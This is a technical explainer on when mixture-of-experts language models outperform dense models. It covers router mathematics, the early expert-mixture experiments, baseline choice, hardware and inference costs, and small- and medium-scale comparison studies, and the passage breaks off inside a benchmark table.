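# When mixture-of-experts models beat dense models: mixed data, interference and expert specialisation

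## What a mixture-of-experts model computes and why mixed data might favour it

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is a neural network in which some layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and run only a few of them on each input. A dense model uses all its parameters (the numbers set during training) on every input. MoE designs are now standard for large language models, which read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. An MoE model can therefore have far more parameters than it uses on any one token.

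One explanation for why MoE models can beat dense ones is that they have more parameters to store things in for the same amount of computation. This explanation does not depend on the kind of data, and it may not be complete. Sun, Nittala and Burkholz (2026), in *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise*, call it an open question what explains the advantage beyond growth in parameters. Another hypothesis, as old as the architecture, is that MoE models handle mixed data better. If a training set mixes program code, French novels and chemistry, a dense model must use the same weights for all three, and a change that helps with one may make the model worse at another. An MoE model can send them to different experts.

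### From the feed-forward block to the MoE layer

A transformer, the network behind most current language models, is a stack of similar blocks. Each token passes through the stack as a vector of D numbers, its hidden state. Inside a block, self-attention first brings in information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward network (FFN) works on each token alone. With X for the block's input, Y for its output and LN for a rescaling step known as layer normalisation:

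$$H = X + \text{SelfAttention}(\text{LN}(X)), \qquad Y = H + \text{FFN}(\text{LN}(H))$$

The usual FFN multiplies the vector by a matrix that widens it to 4D numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix that brings it back to D numbers. The two matrices hold about 8D² weights. In a dense model, every token from every kind of text goes through those same weights.

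An MoE layer leaves attention alone and puts E separate FFNs, plus a small router, where the single FFN was. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, set out the common form. Let h be one token's normalised hidden state. The router is a matrix P with one row per expert, and it computes one score, or logit, for each expert. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive weights that sum to one:

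$$g = P h, \qquad s_e = \frac{\exp(g_e)}{\sum_{j=1}^{E} \exp(g_j)}$$

The layer keeps the set S of the k experts with the highest logits (top-k routing), runs only those, and adds up their weighted outputs:

$$\text{MoE}(h) = \sum_{e \in S} s_e \, \text{FFN}_e(h)$$

Suppose a layer has four experts and k = 2, and a token has the two-number hidden state h = (1, 2). Let the router's rows be (0, 1), (0.5, 0), (1, 0) and (1, −1). The logits are then 2, 0.5, 1 and −1, and the softmax weights are 0.61, 0.14, 0.22 and 0.03. Experts 1 and 3 have the largest weights, so they run. If expert 1 returns (1, 0) and expert 3 returns (0, 1), the layer's output is (0.61, 0.22), which the block adds to the token's vector. (Some models first rescale the two selected weights to sum to one, here 0.73 and 0.27.) Experts 2 and 4 do no arithmetic for this token, and in training it produces no gradient for their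 weights. A second token with h = (2, −1) gets the logits −1, 1, 2 and 3, so it goes to experts 4 and 3. Within the layer, the two tokens share only expert 3 and the router.

The router is a linear map, so tokens with similar hidden states get similar logits and tend to go to the same experts. Wang and colleagues prove a bound to this effect. The router can therefore separate tasks only as far as their hidden states already differ.

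Without some corrective, routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts, and the others hardly train at all. The usual corrective is a load-balancing loss. The loss is the number that training tries to lower, and for language models it is normally the cross-entropy, which is large when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026), in *Slicing and Dicing*, describe a simple version of the extra term:

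$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \alpha \, \mathcal{L}_{LB}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{LB} = E \sum_{i=1}^{E} f_i \, \bar{s}_i$$

Here f_i is expert i's share of the routed tokens in a batch, s̄_i is the average softmax weight the router gave it, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If four experts each have a share and an average weight of ¼, the term equals 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1. If one expert receives every token with full weight, the term equals 4.

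The penalty pushes the router to use the experts evenly, whether or not the data fall into even groups. In a mix of 90% web text and 10% code, code cannot fill one of four equally loaded experts, so any expert that handles code must also handle some web text. Wang and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which each hidden state is the sum of a part common to all tokens and a part specific to that token. They show that a router that nearly minimises the balancing term must score the common part the same for every expert. Routing then depends only on the differences between tokens, which are fewer in uniform data.

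### Active and total parameters

A model's total parameters are all the parameters it stores, and its active parameters are the ones it uses to process one token. The activation rate is active parameters divided by total parameters, which is 1 for a dense model. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model that the French company Mistral AI released in 2023, has about 47 billion total and 13 billion active parameters, according to Sun and colleagues, so its activation rate is about 28%. The rate is above 25%, even though the model runs two of eight experts in each layer, because every token also uses the parameters outside the experts. The six idle experts account for the 34 billion inactive parameters, or about 5.7 billion per expert summed over all layers. All eight experts therefore hold about 45 billion, which leaves a bit under 2 billion outside them, mostly in attention and word tables.

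Extra experts add little compute. With D = 1,000, one more full-size expert adds about 8 million weights to memory, but a token that isn't routed to it needs only 1,000 more multiplications, for the extra router row. Developers also make experts smaller. In the scheme that Li and colleagues use, a layer might run four quarter-width experts, which together match the active size of one ordinary FFN. If the layer stores 64 such experts, it holds as many parameters as sixteen FFNs, and its own activation rate is 1/16.

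### The experiments of 1991

The idea dates from *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991). When a single network learns several subtasks in turn by backpropagation, which uses the output error to correct each weight, the subtasks usually disturb one another. This interference makes the network learn slowly and cope badly with new cases. The paper proposed using several expert networks, with a gating network, the ancestor of the router, to give expert i a probability p_i on each case. When the output is wrong, training corrects the experts responsible and leaves the other experts unchanged.

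Much depended on how they scored the error. Suppose the system first blends the experts' outputs o_i and then compares the blend with the desired output d, so that the error is ‖d − Σ p_i o_i‖². Each expert then has to learn whatever the others leave over, and many experts end up at work on every case. Jacobs and colleagues judged each expert on the whole answer instead:

$$E = -\log \sum_i p_i \, e^{-\frac{1}{2}\|d - o_i\|^2}$$

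With this error function, the expert that already fits a case best gets the largest share of the correction, so the experts become more different from one another. A modern MoE layer blends the outputs of its active experts, much as in the version they rejected, and excludes the others only through top-k selection. Their argument for why experts should specialise therefore does not fully apply to language models.

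Their test used four vowels spoken by 75 people, with each recording reduced to two resonance frequencies of the voice. It compared mixtures of 4 or 8 experts, each able to draw only a straight boundary, with single networks that had 6 or 12 hidden units and roughly the same number of parameters. All four systems classified 90% of the test cases correctly, but the mixtures needed an average of only 1,124 and 1,083 passes through the training data, compared with 2,209 and 2,435 for the single networks. One expert came to handle one pair of easily confused vowels, one or two others handled the other pair, and the rest fell out of use. The speed-up may be fragile, since the re-run in cybertronai's *Vowel discrimination via adaptive mixtures of local experts* did not reproduce it, though the mixture had slightly better average test accuracy than a single network of the same size.

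On a harder version with ten vowels, the mixture did prove more accurate. *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts* (Nowlan and Hinton, 1991) reports error rates on new speakers of 15.1% for the mixture and 23.3% for a single network. But the mixtures started out larger, in one condition with almost 3,600 parameters against just over 1,200, so the comparison does not separate the effect of structure from that of size. Comparisons today have the same problem. Nowlan and Hinton had, though, picked the smallest single network that came close to the best single-network performance, and many of the mixture's experts dropped out during training.

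The other early case concerned vision. Jacobs, Jordan and Barto (1991) trained a modular system to name an object ("what") and say where it was ("where"), and argued that separate modules keep the two tasks from interfering with each other. *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, by Jacobs and Jordan, repeated the experiment with the competitive error. One of nine objects appeared at one of nine places on a simulated retina, and a signal indicated which task to perform. There were three experts, with 36, 18 and no hidden units. In every run, a larger expert learned "what" and the one without hidden units learned "where", which is easier and needs none. However, the gating network's only input was the task signal, so the division into tasks was given in advance, whereas a language model's router has no such label. Jacobs and Jordan also trained a six-expert system to move a simulated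 robot arm under different loads, and it learned faster than a single network.

About a decade later, the "what" and "where" result turned out to depend on the training loss. In *To Modularize or Not To Modularize?*, Bullinaria used simulated evolution to set how many hidden units the two tasks shared. The evolved networks had separate units for each task when trained with squared error, but shared all their units when trained with cross-entropy, and the sharing networks learned the tasks in about half the time. *Understanding the Advantages of Modularity in Neural Systems* explains that squared error, with the outputs used there, gives almost no correction when an answer is completely wrong, so damage from the other task is hard to undo. Cross-entropy avoids this problem. On other pairs of tasks, separate units did better even with cross-entropy, and Bullinaria concluded that their advantage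 depends on the problem. Language models are trained with cross-entropy, so the early vision result alone is a poor basis for expecting separate experts to help them.

Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) introduced sparse routing at scale in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*. They put MoE layers of up to 137 billion parameters between the layers of a recurrent network, a type of language model older than the transformer. These layers had up to thousands of experts but ran only a handful per example. The models beat the previous best on large language-modelling and translation benchmarks with less computation. Their stated motive was to increase capacity and had little to do with interference. They argued that a network's capacity to absorb information depends on its number of parameters, and that sparse routing raises that number without a matching rise in computation.

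### Three claims and a rival account

The hypothesis about mixed data contains three claims, any one of which can be false while the others are true. All three concern the MoE gain, which is the dense model's loss minus the MoE model's loss, under a stated rule for choosing the dense model's size.

The heterogeneity claim is that the gain grows with task heterogeneity, which is how far the sources in a training mix call for different computations. Hinton, in *Mixtures of Experts*, a set of lecture notes, gives the intuition: several local models suit a dataset with several regimes in which input and output relate differently. Sun and colleagues work out a case in which this holds at equal total parameters. Their data have k groups of features. Each input uses one group, but noise creeps into all of them. A dense linear predictor has to read every group and takes in all the noise, while an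 expert reads only its own. In the simplest version there is one feature of variance 1 per group, every true weight is 1, the groups are equally common and the noise has variance σ². Their formulas then give these lowest possible errors:

$$\text{dense: } \frac{k\sigma^2}{1 + k\sigma^2}, \qquad \text{MoE: } \frac{\sigma^2}{1 + \sigma^2}$$

With σ² = 0.25 and a single group, both errors are 0.2. With four groups the dense error rises to 0.5 and the MoE error stays at 0.2. The gap disappears without noise, and the MoE result depends on perfect routing. The example shows that the claim is coherent, but not whether real text behaves this way.

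According to the interference claim, the gain arises because sharing weights hurts the dense model. The harm could be gradient interference, where a training step that lowers the loss on one task raises it on another, or representational interference, where the directions in which a network stores different features overlap. The gain could grow with heterogeneity even if this claim is false, because a more varied corpus also holds more to memorise, and a model with more storage would benefit from that whether or not its tasks interfere. Less interference also doesn't guarantee a lower loss. In the toy networks of *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025), splitting features among experts reduces the overlap between them. However, a dense network with 20 hidden dimensions had a lower loss than MoE networks that divided the same 20 among 4, 10 or 20 experts.

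The specialisation claim is that mixtures help through experts that serve particular kinds of input and that the model needs for those inputs. A router could split tokens in ways unrelated to tasks and still reduce sharing. Experts might also specialise without any benefit, as in the four-vowel experiment, where they divided the work neatly but the mixtures classified no better than the single networks.

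The rival account is that storing more parameters lowers the loss for the same amount of computation, whatever the data. The best evidence for this comes from more than 2,000 training runs by Li and colleagues. With active parameters held fixed, the loss kept falling as they added experts, even when the layers stored 128 times as many FFN parameters as they used. When they cut the FFN into smaller pieces and ran all of them, which changed the structure but not the parameter count, the models got worse. But at the two smallest sizes, 10 and 20 million active parameters, MoE models beat dense ones only when trained on 20 and 5 times as much data, respectively. Every run used the same kind of mixture of web text, code, mathematics and encyclopaedia articles, so the study doesn't show what would have happened on one uniform source.

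The storage and heterogeneity explanations lead to different predictions. If an MoE model's advantage comes only from storage, it should beat a dense model of the same active size by about as much on encyclopaedia articles alone as on a mixture, and its lead should disappear against a dense model with the same total parameters. If the advantage comes only from heterogeneity in the data, it should shrink towards nothing as the data become uniform. Both explanations could be partly right, with some gain on any data and more on mixed data. Experiments would then need to measure how much the gain rises as the data become more mixed.

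## Choosing the dense model to compare against

The MoE gain is the difference between the losses of an MoE model and a dense model, so its size, and sometimes its sign, depends on which dense model is chosen. A dense model has a single size, but an MoE model stores more parameters than it uses on each token, and the gap has grown. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) lists the published sizes of 20 MoE models. Mixtral 8x7B, from 2023, stores 3.6 times as many parameters as it uses on a token. Kimi K3, from 2026, stores 2.8 trillion and uses 104 billion, a ratio of 27. A dense baseline for Kimi K3 could therefore be 27 times larger if it matched the parameters stored rather than those used on a token.

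### Counting the parameters

Some parameters work on every token: attention, the router, normalisation and the word tables. Call these P_always, and let P_expert be the size of one expert summed over all layers. With E experts per layer, of which k run:

$$P_{\text{total}} = P_{\text{always}} + E \, P_{\text{expert}}, \qquad P_{\text{active}} = P_{\text{always}} + k \, P_{\text{expert}}$$

In small models, the embedding and output tables can make up most of P_always. The embedding table holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the output table, which scores candidates for the next token, is the same size. In the smallest dense model of Li, Rothermel and colleagues, these tables make up about 9.6 of the 9.7 million parameters. Their largest MoE model with the same active size stores 15 million parameters, so its activation rate is about 65% counting the tables and about 2% excluding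 them. MoE models lost to dense models at that size, but the result is hard to interpret because the experts replaced only a tiny part of the network. Developers also differ in how they count tables and other extra parts, so published activation rates are approximate.

### What each baseline shows

The baseline most lenient to an MoE model is a dense model with the same number of active parameters, trained on the same tokens. Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOPs, single additions or multiplications) per active parameter per token, so the two models do roughly the same arithmetic. This matched-active comparison shows whether it helps to store extra parameters that most tokens never use. It suits a developer who is short of compute but has memory to spare, and it favours the MoE model because it ignores the memory those extra parameters need. *The qs Inequality* (Adhinarayanan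 and Jayasena, 2026) reports one such pair from the DeepSpeed-MoE project, each with 1.3 billion active parameters, in which the MoE model reached a loss of 2.12 and the dense model 2.34. According to *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026), studies of MoE scaling usually match active parameters because they test whether a sparse model can reach the quality of a dense one with less active compute.

A dense model of that size may be a poor use of the compute, however. If the comparison fixes training compute instead, the two models need to match only in the product 6 × (active parameters) × (training tokens), so each can use the size and token count that suit it best. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) fitted a formula for the loss to more than 280 training runs. According to the formula, the best dense model for a budget of 10²⁰ FLOPs has 1.7 billion parameters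 and trains on 9.7 billion tokens. The best MoE model with 32 experts has 669 million active parameters and trains on 24.9 billion tokens. A matched-active comparison would set that MoE model against a 669-million-parameter dense model, which isn't the best dense model for the budget.

Equal training compute is the right rule for someone with a fixed compute budget and plenty of text and memory, but it still favours the MoE model. In the fitted formula, adding experts always lowered the loss once model size and token count were adjusted. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) reports that a 17.5-billion-parameter MoE model had more than seven times the compute efficiency of its dense equivalent. Because the rule ignores memory, it doesn't limit how sparse the model should be. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, found that the predicted loss kept falling as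 they made the model sparser, up to the edge of their calibrated range, where each token leaves 98.5% of the parameters idle.

Someone limited by memory, such as the owner of a single graphics card, needs a matched-total comparison. The dense model then has as many parameters as the MoE model stores, and the result shows whether running part of the weights can beat running all of them. On the same tokens this favours the dense model, which does more arithmetic on each one. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) contains an extreme case. The MoE model did slightly better than a dense model with equal active compute, which had a perplexity of 34.49 (perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better). A dense model with equal total parameters reached 29.36, but it did about 93 times as much feed-forward computation per token. Matching totals is also the natural choice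 for studying the effect of splitting a network. *Sparsity Moves Computation* examines how dividing the feed-forward block changes what attention does, and experts as wide as the whole dense block would have removed the bottleneck under study.

Fixing training compute as well as total size can offset the dense model's extra arithmetic, because the MoE model then trains on more tokens. Ludziejewski and colleagues did this with models of 1.1 billion total parameters. MoE models with two and four experts reached a lower loss than the dense model, even when the dense model trained past its most efficient number of tokens. They also needed 36% and 61% fewer FLOPs per token, respectively. But the best number of experts depends on how much compute there is for each gigabyte of memory, because when compute is plentiful and memory is scarce, it is better to use every stored weight on every token.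 With a 24-gigabyte card, the best choice according to the formula is 16 experts at 10²¹ FLOPs, 4 at 10²² and a dense model at 10²³. With 640 gigabytes, it is still 16 experts at 10²⁴.

Those MoE models won by training on more text, which a developer may not have, for example in a language with little written material. The strictest comparison therefore fixes total parameters, training compute and data together. An MoE model that uses a quarter of its parameters per token has to process about four times as many tokens to use the same compute, so it makes about four passes over the text for each pass by the dense model. Models usually learn less from repeated text than from new text, but Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025) found in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* that carefully designed MoE models can still win on a mix of web text, mathematics and code.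 Such a win is hard to explain by storage capacity alone, because both models have the same number of parameters. The result doesn't show that mixed data caused the win, since the MoE model also made more passes over the text and the study had no uniform corpus for comparison.

### Equal active parameters, unequal time and cost

Two models that do the same arithmetic can take quite different amounts of time. Tao and colleagues write the ratio of GPU-hours (hours of work on one graphics processor) needed to reach the same loss as:

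$$\frac{H_{\text{MoE}}}{H_{\text{dense}}} = \frac{F_{\text{MoE}}}{F_{\text{dense}}} \times \frac{R_{\text{dense}}}{R_{\text{MoE}}}$$

F is the number of FLOPs a model needs to reach the target, and R is the number of useful FLOPs it completes per GPU-hour. In one hypothetical example, an MoE model needs half as many FLOPs as a dense one. On slow software, the MoE model takes 1.85 units of time, compared with 2 for the dense model. On good software, it takes 1.2 units, making it 1.67 times as fast as the dense model.

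Several things lower R for MoE models. The memory for weights and gradients grows with total parameters, and so does the work of updating them. Tokens have to be sent to whichever GPU holds their experts, and each expert then receives a small, uneven batch, which a GPU processes less efficiently than one large batch. When Tao and colleagues added experts in their older software, which was built for dense models, training slowed down although the arithmetic per token hardly changed. A redesigned system kept most of the dense speed, so the result of a wall-clock comparison depends partly on the software used.

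A training log, *MoE vs Dense 1b*, compares MoE and dense training runs with about one billion active parameters in each model. The MoE model was clearly better at equal numbers of tokens, but the dense model trained much faster. At equal training time, the MoE model pulled ahead only after about 20 hours. When Sarkar and colleagues replaced the FLOP budget with a hardware budget of four GPU servers for five days, the sparsest design could no longer complete the training that the FLOP budget prescribed. The best design was less sparse, and its predicted loss was 0.031 lower than the sparsest design's. In their own training runs, the ranking of models by loss reversed when they counted hardware time instead of FLOPs.

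Running a finished model, known as inference, has a similar problem with memory. Before a GPU can multiply by a weight, it has to read the weight from memory, and it spreads that cost over all the tokens in a batch. An MoE layer has to read every expert that any token in the batch needs. If routing is even and random, a batch of b tokens needs on average this many experts, according to *Inference economics of language models* (2025):

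$$E\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{E}\right)^{b}\right]$$

With 64 experts and 8 active per token, a batch of 8 tokens uses about 42 experts and a batch of 32 uses about 63. A dense model with the same active size reads only 8 experts' worth of weights for the whole batch, so at 32 tokens the MoE model reads about eight times as much feed-forward weight from memory to do the same arithmetic.

The cost of serving an MoE model relative to a dense one depends on the workload. According to the research group Epoch AI, a model processes a long prompt many tokens at a time, so arithmetic limits the speed and an MoE model costs about as much as a dense model of the same active size. When the model has to generate text quickly, batches are smaller, and memory reads and traffic between GPUs limit the speed. Epoch AI roughly estimates that an MoE model running one expert in eight then costs about as much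 as a dense model half its total size, which puts its cost between those of the matched-active and matched-total dense models.

Measurements on small devices agree with this in part. Alfarizy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?*, timed OLMoE, an open model with 1.3 billion active and 6.9 billion total parameters. On a laptop it generated 114.5 tokens per second, about 10% fewer than the dense Llama-3.2-1B, which is a small gap given that the Llama model has only 1.0 billion parameters. OLMoE was also faster than Qwen2.5-1.5B, a dense model with slightly more active parameters. On a small circuit board for embedded devices, OLMoE was 31% slower than the Llama model, used 2.1 times as much energy per token and was slower than the Qwen model too. Its memory use reached the board's limit of 8 gigabytes, while the Llama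 model needed under 2. The router, which chooses the experts, took only a small share of the MoE layers' computing time on the board, less than 9%.

Adhinarayanan and Jayasena, who work at the chip maker AMD, argue that the proper baseline for inference is a dense model of equal quality. To find its size, they use a rule for dense models in which the loss is proportional to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of parameters. For the DeepSpeed-MoE pair this gives:

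$$\left(\frac{2.34}{2.12}\right)^{1/0.076} \approx 3.7$$

A dense model would thus need 3.7 times the MoE model's active parameters to match its loss. A smaller pair of models gives a ratio of 5.3, and they use a ratio of five for every model. In their cost model, a dense model sized this way generates text 4.5 times as fast as DeepSeek-V3, an MoE model with 671 billion total parameters, when each conversation holds 128,000 tokens.

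Those figures are calculated rather than measured in timed runs, and the size of the dense model is uncertain. The formula raises the loss ratio to about the thirteenth power, so small errors in the loss become large errors in size. The calculation also takes DeepSeek-V3's active share to be 8 experts out of 256, or 3.1%, which gives a dense model of about 105 billion parameters, five times the active count. The published active count is 37 billion, and the same multiple gives 185 billion. A dense model of that size would run more slowly, which would narrow its lead. It would also need about five times as much arithmetic per token in training as the MoE model, so a developer short of training compute might still prefer the MoE model.

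### A worked case: TinyStories

Wael (2026), in *Dense vs Sparse Pretraining at Tiny Scale*, compared one MoE model with both a matched-active and a matched-total dense model. Each model had four layers and trained for one pass over 426 million tokens of TinyStories, a small, uniform corpus of simple children's stories. All three used the same optimiser and training schedule. Wael trained each model with three random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the data.

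The MoE model has about 21.06 million parameters, of which 14.77 million, or 70%, are active for each token. The embedding table holds 7.68 million weights (30,008 tokens × 256 hidden dimensions). It is also used to score the next token, so it counts once, and all of it is active. Attention and the other parts of the blocks outside the feed-forward layers hold 0.79 million. Each expert uses the SwiGLU design, which has three weight matrices instead of the older design's two. Each matrix is 256 × 1,024, so an expert has about 0.79 million weights, and the 16 experts (four in each of four layers) have 12.58 million. The router and normalisation weights add a few thousand more. Each token passes through two of the four experts in every layer, so half of the expert weights, 6.29 million, are idle.

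| | Dense, matched-active | MoE | Dense, matched-total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of hidden state | 320 | 256 | 384 |
| Embedding table | 9.60M | 7.68M | 11.52M |
| Other parts outside the feed-forward layers | 0.99M | 0.79M | 1.58M |
| Feed-forward weights, stored | 4.30M | 12.58M | 7.96M |
| Feed-forward weights, active | 4.30M | 6.29M | 7.96M |
| Total parameters | 14.89M | 21.06M | 21.06M |
| Active parameters | 14.89M | 14.77M | 21.06M |
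| Validation loss (mean of three seeds) | 1.6545 | 1.5788 | 1.5608 |
| Training speed (tokens per second) | 58,100 | 54,700 | 59,300 |

The MoE model's loss is 0.0758 lower than that of the matched-active dense model, but 0.0180 higher than that of the matched-total dense model. Chance is unlikely to explain either result, because the three models ranked in the same order for every seed and each model's loss varied by only about 0.002 between seeds. Whether the MoE model appears better or worse than a dense model therefore depends on which dense model is used for comparison.

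The storage account predicts the pattern seen here, in which the MoE model beats a dense model of equal active size but loses that lead at equal total size. Enlarging the dense model from 14.89 to 21.06 million parameters improved it, and the MoE model achieved about four fifths of that improvement while using only 14.77 million parameters per token. The training data were children's stories, which have little variety for experts to divide among themselves. A gain over a dense model of equal active size on a mixed corpus therefore can't by itself support the heterogeneity claim, since a gain of the same sign appears on nearly uniform data. Wael's result doesn't count against that claim either, because the study used only one corpus and the gain might have been larger on mixed data.

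The three models also differ in more than their use of experts, because Wael changed the size of the hidden state to reach the right totals, which also changed the size of the embedding table. The matched-active dense model uses 9.60 million parameters for that table and only 4.30 million for its feed-forward layers. The MoE model uses 6.29 million feed-forward weights on each token, 46% more. Part of the 0.0758 difference may therefore come from how the dense model divides its parameters. A fairer test of the experts alone would keep the hidden state at 256 and give the dense model feed-forward layers 2,048 wide, which would make its active size almost exactly equal to the MoE model's. The matched-total comparison has a similar flaw, though there the dense model performs better despite storing fewer feed-forward weights than the MoE model, 7.96 million against 12.58 million.

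The two models in the matched-total comparison also used different amounts of compute. With the same compute as the dense model, the MoE model could have trained on about 43% more tokens, and its gap in loss was shrinking as training went on. Wael didn't run that comparison, and a longer run would have meant a second pass over the stories. The MoE model did even worse when compared on training time, because the larger dense model trained faster on the single graphics card as well as reaching a lower loss. Better code for sending tokens to experts raised the MoE model's speed to more than 61,000 tokens per second in a separate measurement, so its speed disadvantage may not last.

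The study's small scale limits how far its results apply to large models. Its MoE model stores only 1.4 times as many parameters as it uses on each token, compared with 27 times for Kimi K3, and it has four experts per layer where Kimi K3 has 896. The matched-active and matched-total baselines are therefore close in size, and the MoE model's results had to fall in the narrow range between them or just outside it. The near-tie at equal total parameters may not hold at activation rates of a few per cent, where a matched-total dense model does many times more arithmetic on each token than the MoE model.

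## Training both models well enough for the comparison to count

Even with a dense baseline of the right size, which model wins can depend on how long and how well each was trained. Li and colleagues at StepFun, a Chinese AI company (a different group from Li, Rothermel and colleagues, who wrote *Slicing and Dicing*), found this in their test under strictly equal resources. They trained dense and MoE models that each store about 2 billion parameters, excluding the word tables. They scored the models in bits per character, which is the loss on held-out text in base-2 logarithms, measured per character instead of per token. When both kinds of model trained on 114 billion tokens, an MoE model with an activation rate of 19% did worse, scoring 0.5013 against the dense model's 0.4808. When both had the same training compute instead, an MoE model of almost the same design did better, scoring 0.4857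 against the dense model's 0.4921. Both comparisons used the same mix of data.

### Search, sweep and repetition

The StepFun team first searched for a good MoE design, then varied the activation rate while holding total parameters and compute fixed. Finally, they trained the MoE model on a smaller amount of text, repeated, so that it no longer had extra text. In all, they trained nearly 200 models at the 2-billion-parameter scale and more than 50 at the 7-billion scale.

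The search came first because an MoE model has many more design choices than a dense one, including which layers contain experts, how many experts there are, how wide they are and how many run on each token. Trying every combination would have taken too much compute, so the team settled one choice at a time and kept each one fixed while making the next. The resulting design has one dense layer followed by MoE layers, each with a shared expert that runs on every token alongside the routed ones.

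The shape of the network mattered about as much as the choice between MoE and dense. Twenty MoE models with the same total size and nearly the same active size, but different depths, widths and expert layouts, had final training losses between 1.674 and 1.699, a spread of 1.5%. The best MoE model later beat the dense baseline by 1.3%. These percentages are only roughly comparable because they come from different measures and settings, but an MoE model with a worse shape could plausibly have lost to the dense baseline.

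In the second step, equal compute fixes the number of tokens. If R is the MoE model's compute per token divided by the dense model's, then:

$$D_{\text{MoE}} = \frac{D_{\text{dense}}}{R}$$

The dense model needs 14.4 billion FLOPs per training token and the MoE model with a 20% activation rate needs 3.13 billion, so R is 0.217. The dense model trained on 65 billion tokens, and 65 / 0.217 is about 299 billion, or 4.6 times as many. R is slightly above the activation rate because part of attention's arithmetic depends on the length of the text and doesn't shrink when fewer parameters are active. These are the results at 2 billion total parameters, with compute equal to within 3%:

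| Activation rate | Routed experts run / stored | Training tokens | Bits per character | Gain over dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.7% | 1 / 89 | 541 billion | 0.5048 | −0.0127 |
| 10.8% | 2 / 88 | 468 billion | 0.4967 | −0.0046 |
| 15.0% | 4 / 86 | 375 billion | 0.4896 | 0.0025 |
| 19.9% | 7 / 92 | 299 billion | 0.4857 | 0.0064 |
| 27.5% | 1 / 8 | 223 billion | 0.4907 | 0.0014 |
| 35.0% | 15 / 84 | 180 billion | 0.4892 | 0.0029 |
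| 44.1% | 2 / 8 | 147 billion | 0.4899 | 0.0022 |
| 50.8% | 26 / 84 | 129 billion | 0.4933 | −0.0012 |
| 57.7% | 3 / 8 | 114 billion | 0.4934 | −0.0013 |
| Dense | – | 65 billion | 0.4921 | – |

The MoE models won when the activation rate was between about 15% and 48%, and the best rate was near 20%. The winning margin was small, at 0.0064 bits per character, or about 0.018 nats per token at four characters per token. Because MoE training tends to use hardware less efficiently, the team also trained the dense model with what they call double the compute (the actual ratio is 1.75). That model scored 0.4808 bits per character, 0.0049 better than the best MoE model.

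The rows differ in expert layout as well as activation rate. Three of the runs have eight wide experts, and the others have more than eighty narrow ones. The run at 27.5% uses a single wide expert per token, a layout the team's own search had found inferior: at the same activation rate, one wide expert gave a training loss of 2.0470 and eleven narrow ones gave 2.0338. With a better layout, the best rate at this size might lie somewhat above 20%. The 7-billion models all had narrow experts, and 20% was again the best rate, with 0.4543 compared with 0.4571 at 16% and 0.4580 at 26%.

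The StepFun team concluded from this agreement that the best activation rate doesn't depend on model size, whereas Abnar and colleagues found that larger models do best when sparser. But the StepFun models with 2, 3 and 7 billion parameters all received nearly the same compute per stored parameter, about 4.3 × 10¹¹ FLOPs. The formula of Ludziejewski and colleagues implies that the best number of experts falls as compute grows relative to memory, so a 20% rate may be best only near the ratio StepFun tested.

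The margins were larger at 7 billion parameters. The MoE model beat the equal-compute dense model by 0.0193 and a dense model with 1.9 times the compute by 0.0051. But the equal-compute dense model trained on only 10.5 tokens per parameter, about half the minimum of 20 that the team set for sufficient training. That minimum is open to dispute. By the formula of Ludziejewski and colleagues, the best dense model for the same compute has about 10 billion parameters and trains on about five tokens per parameter. The dense model at 2 billion parameters trained on 30 tokens per parameter, so the MoE model's smaller advantage at that size is safer evidence.

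To explain the middle range, Li and colleagues suggest that below 10% a model has too few active parameters to store knowledge well, and above 50% it runs so many experts that they specialise less. They did not measure specialisation, so the link is a conjecture.

### The cost of repeating text

The equal-compute MoE models had still trained on several times as much text as the dense models. To remove this advantage, the StepFun team gave the 7-billion-parameter MoE models only the 68 billion tokens that the dense model had used, and repeated them until the compute matched. The model with a 20% activation rate needed 4.65 passes and scored 0.4590, 0.0047 worse than with all-new text but still 0.0146 better than the dense model. At 3 billion parameters, an MoE model that made 4.8 passes over 65 billion tokens scored 0.4757, compared with 0.4833 for the dense model.

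The claim that MoE models can beat dense models with equal total parameters, compute and data is based on these runs. They cover only the 3- and 7-billion-parameter sizes, where the dense models were trained on 19 and 10.5 tokens per parameter, respectively. The dense models therefore had the least training for their size in the strictest comparison.

Milder repetition did less harm. With two passes over half as much text, the best MoE model scored 0.4549, almost the same as the 0.4543 it reached on new text, and models at less suitable activation rates scored slightly better than on new text. An earlier version of the study, *Can Mixture-of-Experts Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resources?* (Li, Lo and colleagues, 2025), concluded that a second pass improves MoE models, perhaps because it helps the router. The final version claims only that MoE models may tolerate about two passes,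 and reports that further passes hurt.

The loss hides part of the cost. The team fine-tuned the 7-billion models, meaning that they trained them further on a fixed set of examples, and then ran 16 benchmarks. The dense model here is the one with 1.9 times the compute. These are some of the scores, in per cent correct:

| Benchmark | Dense, 130 billion tokens | MoE, 316 billion tokens | MoE, 68 billion tokens repeated |
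|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 31.26 | 32.92 | 24.57 |
| MMLU-Redux (a corrected selection from MMLU) | 28.90 | 30.93 | 23.73 |
| CMMLU (a similar test in Chinese) | 31.23 | 31.62 | 32.11 |
| DROP (reading with simple arithmetic) | 32.32 | 35.13 | 30.93 |
| MuSR (reasoning about short stories) | 35.98 | 35.58 | 48.94 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.34 | 15.54 | 11.22 |

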